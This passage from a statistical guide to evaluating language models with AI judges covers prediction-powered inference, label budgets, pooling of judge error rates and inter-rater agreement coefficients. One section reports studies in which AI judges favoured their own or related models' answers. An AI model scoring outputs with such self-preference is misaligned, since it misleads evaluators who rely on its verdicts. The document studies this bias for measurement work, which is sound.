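| 50% | 0.64 | 36 |
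| 25% | 0.57 | 43 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 61 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 75 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 93 |

Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if R² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By that standard, the same judge is worth using at a prevalence of 25%, borderline at 10% and too poor to use below about 4%. In large samples, PPI++ is no less precise than using the human labels alone, even when the judge is poor, so the lower cut-off is probably best read as a warning that the judge's verdicts won't save much labelling.

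Chen, Guo and Li show the same range of outcomes on medical and biological data, using prediction models instead of a judge. Estimating average blood pressure to a set precision took 187 measurements without a model and 142 with their best one, which had an R² of 0.26. Estimating the share of skin images showing melanoma, which was 1.8%, took 1,334 labels without a model and 1,296 with one. A model that identified pancreatic cells had an R² of 0.97 but reduced the number of labels needed only from 785 to 325. The pool held 500 unlabelled cells, so even perfect predictions would have left 285 to label.

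### Different judge quality in different strata

In Kim's two-stratum example, an evaluator saves labels by labelling fewer outputs where the judge is reliable. Each stratum has 500 judged outputs, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the target is 200 effective labels. The smallest design that meets the target uses 33 labels in the first stratum and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Kim compares this with a design that uses 150 and 45 labels, or 195 in total, to reach the same precision.

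That comparison overstates the saving, because the 195-label design puts most of the labels where the judge is already reliable. Uniform sampling, which labels the same share of both strata, needs about 102 labels, so the saving is about 8%. In Kim's wider comparison with uniform sampling, the saving reaches 12.9% when the two R² values are 0.8 and 0.1, but barely exceeds 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. Such savings hardly justify the risk of guessing wrong about where the judge fails, unless the evaluator already knows that it fails in a particular domain.

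### Comparing two models

To compare two models, the evaluator has to decide how small a difference matters. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For 80% power and a conventional 5% significance level, the formula in Chen and colleagues' power analysis comes to

n per model = (2.8/Δ)² × [S_A²(1 − R_A²) + S_B²(1 − R_B²)]

where Δ is the difference and S² is the variance of the human labels for each model. Suppose that one model breaks the rubric 20% of the time and another 30%. Human labels alone would require about 290 per model to detect this. With verdicts from the example's judge, about 125 are enough.

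At rates like these, the running example's 100 labels per model give 80% power to detect a gap of about 17 points without the judge and 11 points with it. This calculation assumes that the models answered separate prompts. If they answered the same prompts, how much the judge helps depends on how well the difference between its verdicts on each prompt correlates with the difference between the human labels. That correlation can be higher or lower than the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

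### The most that any judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can avoid the (1 − R²) in these formulas. Such a method can make human labels worth at most 1/(1 − R²) times their number. The proof applies to yes-or-no labels and verdicts with random sampling, and PPI++ reaches the limit when the pool is very large.

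Their main result concerns judges that are no better than the model under test. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model gets a positive score, then R² is at most 0.5, so the verdicts can at most double the effective number of labels. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is right about 85% of its answers, 300 labels combined with the verdicts are equivalent to at most 600 labels alone.

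The condition isn't unusual. In this example, a rule that marked every answer correct would agree with the true labels 90% of the time, which is more often than the judge does. The same can happen with rare behaviours. When only 5% of outputs break a rubric, marking every output clean is right 95% of the time, so a judge with 90% agreement falls below the limit.

The running example's judge agrees with people on 90% of outputs, while 76% of the outputs are clean, so its verdicts can more than double the value of the labels. More generally, Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that makes only a fraction ε of the model's mistakes can multiply the value of the labels by at most 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could at most quadruple it.

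In their tests with 2024 models on MMLU exam questions and MT-Bench expert comparisons of chatbot answers, the best possible gain was usually below a factor of two, and often far below it. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer helped, and pushed the gain slightly above two for one model that was 5% less accurate than its judge. The researchers expect larger gains where judging is much easier than the task, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Many rubrics probably meet the first condition, since noticing that a reply flatters the user is easier than solving a hard exam question.

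High agreement, however, doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will need fewer human labels. If 5% of outputs break the rubric and the judge flags 5% at random, it will agree with people on 90.5% of outputs, and the rate it estimates will be correct on average. But its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are bad, so R² is zero and the evaluator needs as many labels as without the judge.

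### Deciding whether a judge agrees with people often enough

Many evaluators want to know whether a judge's agreement with human labels passes a threshold. The number of labels they need depends mainly on how far the judge's true agreement is from that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80%. If the true agreement is 90%, about 110 random labels give an 80% chance that the 95% interval will lie above the threshold. If it is 86%, the same chance requires about 320 labels.

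For judges that give scores, researchers often use the intra-class correlation (ICC) to measure how similar the judge's and a person's scores are for the same output. This is the statistic used earlier to measure similarity between outputs from one prompt. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the number of labels needed to estimate the ICC to within a chosen error. The bound assumes normally distributed scores, a reasonably large sample and an ICC that is not close to 1. Under similar assumptions, a standard approximation from Ronald Fisher gives an observed ICC of 0.75 a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.85 with 50 items, and about 0.65 to 0.82 with 100.

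Unell and colleagues also compared seven ways of choosing outputs for people to label, including random sampling, on four datasets. Choosing from clusters of outputs worked best. In the abstract, they report up to 41% better precision than random sampling, while on their poster they report up to 31% for cluster-based sampling with small budgets.

A later method from much the same group, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), chooses a whole set of outputs at once. Several other models score every output along with the judge. The method then draws 20 random candidate sets and computes the judge's agreement with the other models in each. People label the set in which this agreement is closest to its value over all the outputs. The idea is that if the judge's agreement with other models is typical in a set, its agreement with people will probably be typical there too.

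The researchers tested Metric Match on summaries, stories and medical texts from four datasets of 300 items each, with 15 sets of human scores in total. They used five models as judges, which gave 75 combinations of judge and score set. Across budgets of 5 to 50 labels and four measures of agreement, Metric Match had an average error 18.7% lower than random selection and needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error.

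Metric Match's advantage is small in any single use. It had the lower error in about 84% of the combinations when errors were averaged over 40 trials, but in only about 54% of individual trials. The advantage also shrinks as the number of labels grows. For the ICC, Metric Match had the lower error in 64% of individual trials with 5 labels and 48% with 50.

The researchers then tested whether Metric Match led to better decisions than random selection at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. They counted a win when only Metric Match led to the correct decision. The win rate was 65.2% when they averaged over trials within each combination and 57.0% for individual trials. Metric Match is therefore most useful when each label is very expensive and the budget covers a few dozen at most. Its estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased, and the usual margins of error don't strictly apply because they assume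 a random sample.

Passing the threshold also doesn't rule out a large bias. Dorner and colleagues point out that 90% agreement allows an error of ten points in either direction, so a judge could still rank two models in the wrong order when they are nearly 20 points apart.

### Are 50 or 100 labels enough?

For some of these aims, 50 or 100 labels are enough. The table shows what different numbers of randomly sampled labels would establish about the running example if the judge performed about as well as it did on the 600.

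| Labels | Positives among them | 95% interval for sensitivity | 95% margin for prevalence (PPI++) | 95% interval for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 65% to 99% | ±7.8 points | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 24 | 74% to 98% | ±5.5 points | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 48 | 78% to 95% | ±3.9 points | 85% to 93% |
| 600 | 144 | 84% to 94% | ±2.2 points | 88% to 92% |

A hundred labels give a usable estimate of prevalence for the whole pool and would show that this judge agrees with people more than 80% of the time. But they give a poor estimate of how many violations it misses. If the prevalence were 5%, the sample would contain about five violations, and even if the judge caught all five, that would show only that its sensitivity is probably above 57%. These figures also assume that every output comes from a different prompt. A hundred labels are too few for separate estimates for six models or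 four domains, since each model would get only 16 or 17.

Arawjo's software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Chen, Guo and Li found their formulas least reliable with fewer than about 25 labels. With 20 labels and a very accurate judge, the formulas predicted about 10% more power than the evaluator would get.

### Why a pilot can mislead

These calculations need a value for R², which evaluators usually estimate by labelling a pilot sample. With 50 labels and an observed R² of 0.57, Fisher's approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.73, though this is only a rough guide for yes-or-no labels. To match the precision of 600 human labels alone, the evaluator would need about 385 labels if R² is at the low end of that interval and about 165 if it is at the high end.

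Suppose the pilot gives an R² of 0.73 and the evaluator collects 165 labels, but the true value is 0.57. Those labels are then worth about 380 instead of 600, and the margin for the prevalence is ±4.3 points instead of ±3.4. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low R² or checking the result over a range of plausible values. Planning for 0.4 here would mean collecting about 360 labels. If the judge turned out to be better than that, the estimate would just be more precise than the evaluator needed.

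A pilot systematically overstates R² if the evaluator tries several judges on it and keeps the best, or if its cases are unusually clear.

### Why tuning labels cannot also test the judge

Evaluators usually improve a judge by comparing its verdicts with some human labels, rewording its prompt and trying again. Those labels then no longer give a fair measure of the judge's errors. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt each truly agree with human labelers 85% of the time, and the evaluator tests them all on the same 100 labels. If the versions' mistakes were unrelated, the best would score about 92% by luck. Their mistakes overlap because they judge the same outputs, but even with a correlation of 0.5, the best would score about 90%.

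The bias then carries over into the corrected rate. If the tuned judge overstates the rate by two points on the labelled outputs but by five on the rest of the pool, PPI subtracts two points and leaves the estimate three points too high. The interval doesn't widen to reflect the remaining error.

Arawjo notes that systems for building judges rarely keep the two kinds of labels apart, although separate validation and test sets are routine in machine learning. Separating them loses fairly little precision. If the evaluator in the running example set aside 150 of the 600 labels for tuning, the PPI++ margin from the other 450 would be ±2.6 points instead of ±2.2. The tuning labels don't have to be a random sample, so the evaluator could choose difficult cases for them. Any labelled outputs that appear as examples in the judge's prompt belong with the tuning labels.

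When labels are too scarce to set any aside, Chen, Guo and Li suggest cross-fitting. The evaluator divides the labels into, for example, five parts, tunes the judge on four, measures its errors on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. This suits automatic tuning, where a program can start afresh each time, but not a person who rewrites the prompt by hand and remembers the outputs from the previous round. For manual tuning, the test labels have to stay hidden until the prompt is final, and if the results lead to another rewrite, the new version needs new test labels.

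## Can labels from one model or domain stand in for another?

The 25 labels in each cell are too few to estimate the judge's error rates for that cell. The usual remedy is to pool all 600 labels, estimate one sensitivity and one specificity, and apply them to every cell. Pooling assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model and in every domain.

If that assumption is wrong, the comparisons can be wrong even when the overall rate is accurate. Suppose two models both break the rubric 25% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the violations by either. Its specificity is 95% for model A and 85% for model B, perhaps because B's harmless answers use wording that the judge mistakes for violations. The judge then flags 26.25% of A's outputs and 33.75% of B's, a gap of 7.5 points between models with the same true violation rate.

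Using the pooled specificity of 90% in the Rogan–Gladen formula for both models gives 20.3% for A and 29.7% for B. The average is still 25%, but the false gap has widened to 9.4 points. The formula subtracts the same false-alarm rate from both models' rates, which leaves the gap unchanged, then divides by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is 0.8 here and so widens the gap. With 4,000 judged outputs per model, the 95% margin on this gap is only about ±2.6 points, so the evaluator would confidently report a difference that doesn't exist.

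At a 25% rate, each point of difference in specificity adds about 0.9 points to the false gap, and each point of difference in sensitivity adds about 0.3.

### When only the true rate differs

Pooling works better if the models differ in how often they break the rubric but the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues simulated this case using a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They kept the true rate in the pool at 50% and varied the rate among the labelled items from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed.

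PPI underestimates the rate here because it subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled items, and that error depends on the mix of positives and negatives. When 25% of the labelled items are positive, the judge flags 45% of the labelled items, so it seems to overstate the rate by 20 points. In the pool it flags 60%, which is 10 points above the true rate of 50%. PPI still subtracts 20 points and gives 40%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 50%.

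The table compares the corrections in two illustrative cases. In the first, as above, the models have the same true rate, but the judge's specificity differs between them. In the second, their true rates are 15% and 35%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 90% for both.

| Method | Gap when only specificity differs | Gap when only the true rate differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 20 points |
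| Judge's raw rates | 7.5 | 16 |
| PPI, pooled labels | 7.5 | 16 |
| PPI++, pooled labels | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled labels | 9.4 | 20 |
| PPI or PPI++, each model's own labels | 0 on average | 20 on average |

PPI++ is the most precise of the three corrections when the labels come from the model under test, but it shrinks real differences the most when the labels are borrowed. Rogan–Gladen is therefore the better choice for borrowed labels, but only where the judge's error rates are likely to carry over.

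Lee and colleagues justify that assumption by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both sets. Using the same judge and prompt is necessary but not enough, because sensitivity is an average over easy and hard violations. If the judge catches 98% of blatant violations and 70% of subtle ones, its sensitivity is about 92% for a model whose violations are 80% blatant and 78% for one whose violations are 70% subtle. A model that developers have trained to avoid the obvious violations will probably have a lower true violation rate and subtler violations, so the judge's sensitivity would fall along with the true rate. Chen and colleagues list error rates that vary with the input as an unsolved problem for these corrections.

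The assumption that existing labels can stand in for new ones is most credible for a new batch of outputs from the same model on the same kind of prompt, and much less credible for a different model or subject.

### How much judges' errors vary

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measured J for two judges on two models' answers to maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Judge | Subject | J for Gemma 3 12B | J for Qwen 2.5 7B |
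|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Maths | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Maths | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened this false deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Estimating the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which includes the true difference but is too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ with each model's own labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

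The maths results show that a significance test can miss a violation of the assumption. For both judges, the interval for the difference in J included zero, so pooling looked acceptable. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero. In the running example, each model has 100 labels, about 75 of them clean, so a test would miss a difference between specificities of 95% and 85% nearly half the time.

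A judge's error rate can also differ between its own answers and those of other models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked it, and all eight models favoured themselves. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the effect, and in conversations with simulated patients it was about half as large. The study compared judges with each other and not with doctors, so it shows that judges favour their own answers more than other judges do, but not how often each judge is wrong.

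Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar preference for related models in four older open-weight families. In head-to-head comparisons, a family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs barely changed the effect. The judges also predicted text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it.

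Two other studies found no such preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections on a task with no right answer, to separate self-preference from writing style and quality. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had made it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from judge scores for the same answers and found no significant family preference for any of three model families. In the biology test above, the Gemma judge underrated the Gemma model and overrated Qwen.

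The preference therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task, so an evaluator can't assume it is present or absent. If one of the six models in the running example comes from the judge's family, the human labels on that model's outputs are the last ones to replace with labels on other models' outputs.

Labels on one rubric are an even poorer substitute for labels on another. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with three experts on 200 conversations in which one person offered another support. The weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 that Kim cites comes from this comparison, and the median over the 21 dimensions was 0.60. Kappa between the experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, and the two sets of kappas had a correlation of 0.67. Much of the variation therefore comes from the dimensions.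 Experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice and poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. The judge will probably be less reliable on questions that divide experts, so an evaluator can use expert disagreement to guess where those questions are.

### Sharing the weight but not the error rates

The evaluator can use the pooled labels to set λ, the weight that PPI++ puts on the judge's verdicts. This only reduces precision somewhat, as long as each model's correction still uses a random sample of that model's own outputs. In the example with specificities of 95% and 85%, 100 labels per model would give a gap of zero on average, which is correct, with a margin of about ±8 points. That margin is three times as wide as the one around the false gap of 9.4 points.

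Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, combined labels from other tasks with each task's own labels. They had 72 tasks, each measuring how much a model's answers to election questions changed in meaning when the prompt described the user differently. People labelled 40 pairs of answers per task, and GPT-5 mini scored all 186 pairs in each task. For each task, the method uses the other 71 to learn a curve that converts GPT-5 mini's scores into likely human scores. It then corrects the converted scores with the task's own labels, so a badly fitting curve doesn't bias the result.

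In a trial that treated GPT-5 mini's scores as the truth and used GPT-4o mini as the judge, this method had lower errors and narrower intervals than PPI++. With real human labels, its intervals were also narrower than plain PPI's, but the researchers couldn't check its accuracy because nobody had labelled all the data.

Emmenegger and colleagues also prove that the borrowed curve can improve on PPI++ only if it isn't a straight line, because λ already makes any straight-line adjustment. A yes-or-no verdict takes only two values, and a straight line fits any two points, so borrowing a curve from other cells in the running example would gain nothing with the judge's verdicts but might help with its scores. They also found that intervals were too narrow when they tuned λ on a task's own few labels, and that fixing λ at 1 improved coverage. This is another reason not to fit a separate λ to 25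 labels.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between using only a cell's own labels and treating all cells as identical. It pulls each cell's estimate toward a common value, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the standard formula:

pooled estimate = common value + w × (cell's own estimate − common value), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

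Here σ² is the sampling variance of the cell's estimate, and τ² is the variance of the true values across cells. The evaluator estimates τ² from how much the cells' estimates vary beyond what sampling noise would produce. Using values estimated from the same data is called empirical Bayes.

Suppose the cells' true rates average 25% with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 25 labels per cell, the standard error of a cell's observed rate is 8.7 points, so the weight on that rate, w, is 64/(64 + 75), or 0.46. If 11 of a cell's 25 outputs (44%) break the rubric, the pooled estimate for that cell is about 34%. Averaged over cells, the mean squared error is 46% of what it would be without pooling.

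The average hides some losses. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the exact condition for one cell, which is that pulling its estimate toward the common value lowers its MSE if and only if

(1 − w)² × (common value − cell's true value)² < (1 − w²) × σ²

The left side is the squared bias that pooling adds, and the right side is the variance it removes. In the example, pooling helps cells with true rates between about 11% and 39% and harms the rest, typically about two of the 24. In those cells a model behaves unusually well or badly, and a safety evaluator may care about them most. The evaluator should report each cell's own estimate beside the pooled one, and collect more labels where the two differ a lot.

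The same formula works for the judge's error rates. With about 75 clean labels per model, a specificity near 90% has a standard error of 3.5 points. If true specificities vary between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, w is about 0.68. Specificities of 95% and 85% would then become, on average, about 93% and 87%, and the false gap of 9.4 points would fall to about 3. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) recommends partial pooling of a judge's calibration across rubrics, even for a rubric with only five labels. But its experiments use one rubric and a synthetic judge, so they don't test the pooling.

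*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato and Akpinar, 2024) tested partial pooling on language models' accuracy by topic. It pulled each topic's own average toward a prediction from a regression on the other topics. On several datasets, the resulting estimates were consistently more precise than either the average or the prediction alone. Their confidence intervals were narrower than those from the topic's own labels and still covered the true value about as often as they should. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* pulls PPI estimates toward the judge's predictions instead. This preserves more of the real differences between cells if the judge can detect them, but it also reintroduces some of the judge's bias.

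More recently, *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how three models' accuracy varied with features such as difficulty or question length. It used eight benchmarks of 500 questions each, with 50, 100 or 200 labels. Every question had six automated signals, including Claude Opus 4.6's scores and the model's own confidence. The table shows how many times smaller the MSE was than with labels alone, averaged over all the tests.

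| Correction | Improvement in MSE |
|---|---|
| Separate correction in each of five strata | 0.79 times (worse than labels alone) |
| One set of weights for the whole benchmark | 1.57 times |
| Local weights, judge's score only | 1.05 times |
| Local weights, all six signals | 5.53 times |

The local weights draw on questions with similar values of the feature, and a penalty pulls them toward zero, where the estimate relies on the labels alone. This is related to partial pooling but isn't the formula above. The comparison is also a little unfair to the stratified method, which the researchers adapted from one designed to estimate an overall average. Still, fully separate corrections did harm at the label budgets most evaluators have. The largest gain required both local weights and several signals, and it came on benchmarks with answer keys, where a strong judge can often work out the right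 answer itself.

### Labelling the same prompts for every model

Comparisons between models can also become more precise without borrowing any labels. If all six models answered the same prompts, the evaluator can draw 25 prompts per domain and label every model's answer to each. This still gives 25 random outputs per cell and 600 labels in total, but any two models now share 100 labelled prompts. The variance of the difference between their rates is

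variance = (S_A² + S_B² − 2ρ S_A S_B)/n

where n is the number of shared prompts, S_A and S_B are the standard deviations of the two models' labels, and ρ is the correlation between the labels on the same prompt. When both rates are 25% and ρ is 0.5, the standard error falls from 6.1 points with separate prompts to 4.3. Separate prompts would need 200 labels per model to match that.

Testing both models on the same prompts requires fewer labels because prompts on which they get the same verdict contribute nothing to the difference between them. If the models answer separate prompts and their outputs are paired at random, about 37 or 38 of every 100 pairs get different verdicts. If they answer the same prompts and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, about 19 do.

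The evaluator can roughly estimate the correlation ρ before labelling anything, using the judge's verdicts on all 4,000 prompts. Unrelated judge errors make the correlation look weaker than it is, while errors caused by the prompt itself make it look stronger.

The same correlation makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise. With six answers per prompt and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 3.5, so the 600 labels estimate the rate only as precisely as 171 independent ones would. The margin of error for the whole pool widens from ±3.5 to about ±6.5 points. Because the outputs share prompts, the evaluator also can't sample each output by its own judge score, but can group the prompts by how many of the six answers the judge flagged.

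Sharing prompts doesn't make it safe to share the judge's error rates. A confusing question that leads the judge to flag both models' answers cancels out of the difference, but false alarms that one model's style provokes do not. Zhang and colleagues derive a correction that avoids this problem by working with the difference directly:

gap = average label difference on labelled prompts − β × (average verdict difference on labelled prompts − average verdict difference on all prompts)

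The label difference is model A's human label minus model B's on the same prompt, and the verdict difference is the same subtraction for the judge. β has the same role as λ, so a poor value reduces precision but doesn't bias the estimated gap, even if the judge treats the two models differently. If the verdict differences explained 40% of the variance in the label differences, the standard error in the example would fall from 4.3 to about 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues give only the theory for this estimator and did not test it on real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* advises keeping both models' answers to a prompt together when computing the interval by resampling.

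## How should a double-labelled overlap be drawn and scored?

All the corrections so far treat the human label as correct. In the running example, 504 of the 600 labelled outputs each have a label from only one person. If someone else would have labelled many of them differently, the results depend partly on who did the labelling. Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, calls two raters interchangeable when they agree closely enough that a researcher can use either one's labels. To test for this, two people independently label the 96 outputs in the overlap.

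### Drawing the overlap

The evaluator should draw the overlap at random before labelling starts, taking four of the 25 sampled outputs in each cell. A supervisor who picks the outputs later may favour puzzling ones, which would make agreement look worse than it is. Annotators shouldn't know which outputs a second person will also label, because they would probably take more care over those, and the measured agreement would then overstate how reliable the labels are on the other 504 outputs.

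If all six models answered the same 25 prompts in each domain, the evaluator can also avoid repeating prompts in the overlap. For each domain, the evaluator shuffles the prompts, then selects one model's outputs for the first four, another model's outputs for the next four, and so on. A confusing prompt then affects at most one output in the overlap.

When several people share the labelling, the second labels should rotate among them. Four annotators form six pairs, so each pair labels 16 of the 96 outputs, four from each domain. An annotator who interprets the rubric unusually will then disagree with all three colleagues. If one senior person gave all the second labels, any unusual interpretation of theirs would look like everyone else's error.

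The overlap should also run through the whole labelling period, for example with 16 outputs in every batch of 100. People's standards can drift as they see more outputs, and an overlap finished in the first week can't reveal that. If two people drift in the same direction, they will still agree with each other, but having each of them relabel some outputs they labelled earlier would reveal the change.

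### What the annotators should not see

Each annotator should see the prompt, the output and the rubric, but not the model's name, the judge's verdict or the other annotator's label. An annotator who leans towards the judge's verdict makes the judge look more accurate than it is, and if both annotators see the verdict, they will also agree with each other more often. Knowing the model's name could make annotators stricter with one model, which would look like a real difference between models. The evaluator may also have to remove model names from the outputs, though a distinctive style will sometimes reveal the model anyway.

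Two labellers may agree more often when both see the same suggested label. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) is a set of harmful prompts for testing the safety of Arabic language models. Two experts labelled 500 prompts without seeing each other's decisions. They judged whether each prompt was harmful and, if so, whether the category it already carried, such as privacy or hate, was correct. They agreed about the category for 94.2% of prompts, but both had seen the same suggestion. Abdelnasser and colleagues point out that the experts were confirming a category rather than choosing one freely. They would probably have agreed less often if each had picked from a list of eleven categories.

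The evaluator should calculate agreement from the labels given before the annotators discuss their differences or a third person settles them. Discussion may well improve the labels in the overlap, but the 504 outputs with one label never go through it, so only the original rate of disagreement applies to them. If the annotators rewrite the rubric halfway through, the evaluator should calculate agreement separately for each version.

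### Observed agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the 96 outputs came out as follows (illustrative numbers).

| | Second person: breaks the rubric | Second person: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: breaks the rubric | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| First person: does not | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 22 | 74 | 96 |

Observed agreement, P_o, is the share of outputs on which the two labels match, here (18 + 69)/96, or 90.6%. Some of these matches would happen even if people labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

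P_e = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

kappa = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

Here a and b are the shares of outputs that the first and second person mark positive. In the example they are 24.0% and 22.9%, which gives a P_e of 64.1% and a kappa of (0.906 − 0.641)/(1 − 0.641), or 0.74. This estimate is rough because the overlap has only 96 outputs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

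### Other coefficients

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all annotators' labels were shuffled among the outputs. For two yes-or-no labels per output, D_e is 2 × m₁ × m₀/(M(M − 1)), where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of positive and negative labels and M is their total. The example has 45 positive and 147 negative labels, so D_e is 0.361 and alpha is also 0.74.

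*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, attributes alpha's popularity to its flexibility: it works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with scores as well as categories. The guide also describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label every item, but the two can differ slightly because kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies and alpha pools them. Suppose one annotator marks 35% of outputs positive, and the other marks 15%, all of them among the first annotator's positives. They agree on 80% of outputs, and kappa is 0.49, while alpha is about 0.47. Kappa is slightly higher because its chance agreement is lower when one annotator is stricter than the other.

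For an overlap with rotating pairs, alpha is better than Cohen's kappa. Kappa would have to be calculated separately for each pair's 16 outputs, which is far too few. Alpha also pools the annotators' label frequencies, which is appropriate because the evaluator wants to know whether it matters which annotator labelled the other 504 outputs.

For ordered grades, the usual choice is weighted kappa:

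weighted kappa = 1 − Σ w × observed share / Σ w × expected share

The sums run over all pairs of grades, and w is the penalty for each pair. Linear weights use the distance between the grades, and quadratic weights use its square. On a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2 with linear weights, and 16 times as much with quadratic weights. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the labels. Weighted kappa can be high even if two raters often give different grades, as with the hidden-law judge that Huang and colleagues checked.

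AC1, a coefficient that Gwet devised, has the same form as Cohen's kappa but a different chance term. For yes-or-no labels it is

P_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share that the two people mark positive. The reasoning is that people guess only on outputs they find hard, and that half of those guesses match by luck. The formula takes the share of hard outputs to be 4π(1 − π), so it assumes that guessing becomes rare when nearly all the labels are the same. In the example, P_e is 36% and AC1 is 0.85.

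### Kappa when the behaviour is rare

The difference between kappa and AC1 grows as positives become rarer. In every row of this table, the two people agree on 90% of outputs and mark the same share positive.

| Share each person marks positive | Kappa | AC1 | Share of one person's positives that the other confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% |
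| 5% | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% |

The argument for replacing kappa is that it can be low even when annotators are accurate. Suppose two people each label 95% of violations and 95% of clean outputs correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on 90.5% of outputs whatever the prevalence of violations. But their kappa is 0.81 when half the outputs are violations and 0.45 when 5% are. AC1 would be 0.81 and 0.89 in the same two cases. An evaluator who compared domains by kappa might blame the annotators in the domain where violations are rare.

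The last row of the table shows why AC1 can mislead an evaluator looking for a rare behaviour. The two people never mark the same output positive, yet AC1 is 0.89. Even in the example with equally skilled annotators, half the outputs that either person marks positive at a prevalence of 5% are clean. The lower kappa reflects a real problem with using those labels to find violations, even though the annotators are no worse.

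In a study by Abdelnasser and colleagues, two experts labelled 1,440 model responses, partly to record which variety of Arabic each used. The experts agreed on 98.1% of responses, but kappa was only 0.42 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.59) while AC1 was 0.98, because nearly all the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic. Only 22 had a different final label, and the experts disagreed on 27. AC1 is a fair guide to the claim that the models almost always replied in the standard form, but the low kappa correctly suggests that the experts were unreliable at identifying the few dialect replies.

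The choice of coefficient also affects which question looks harder to label. Refusal looks harder than safety by kappa, but easier by AC1 or observed agreement. The experts agreed 90.8% of the time on whether a response was a refusal (kappa 0.67, AC1 0.87) and 85.8% of the time on whether it was safe (kappa 0.71, AC1 0.72).

AC1 shouldn't replace kappa when the positives matter most. James notes that some recent studies with very uneven labels report both. That is reasonable, but the four counts in the two-by-two table are more useful because readers can calculate every coefficient from them, as well as the share of positives that the second person confirmed. Evaluators should avoid comparing kappas between models or domains with very different prevalence.

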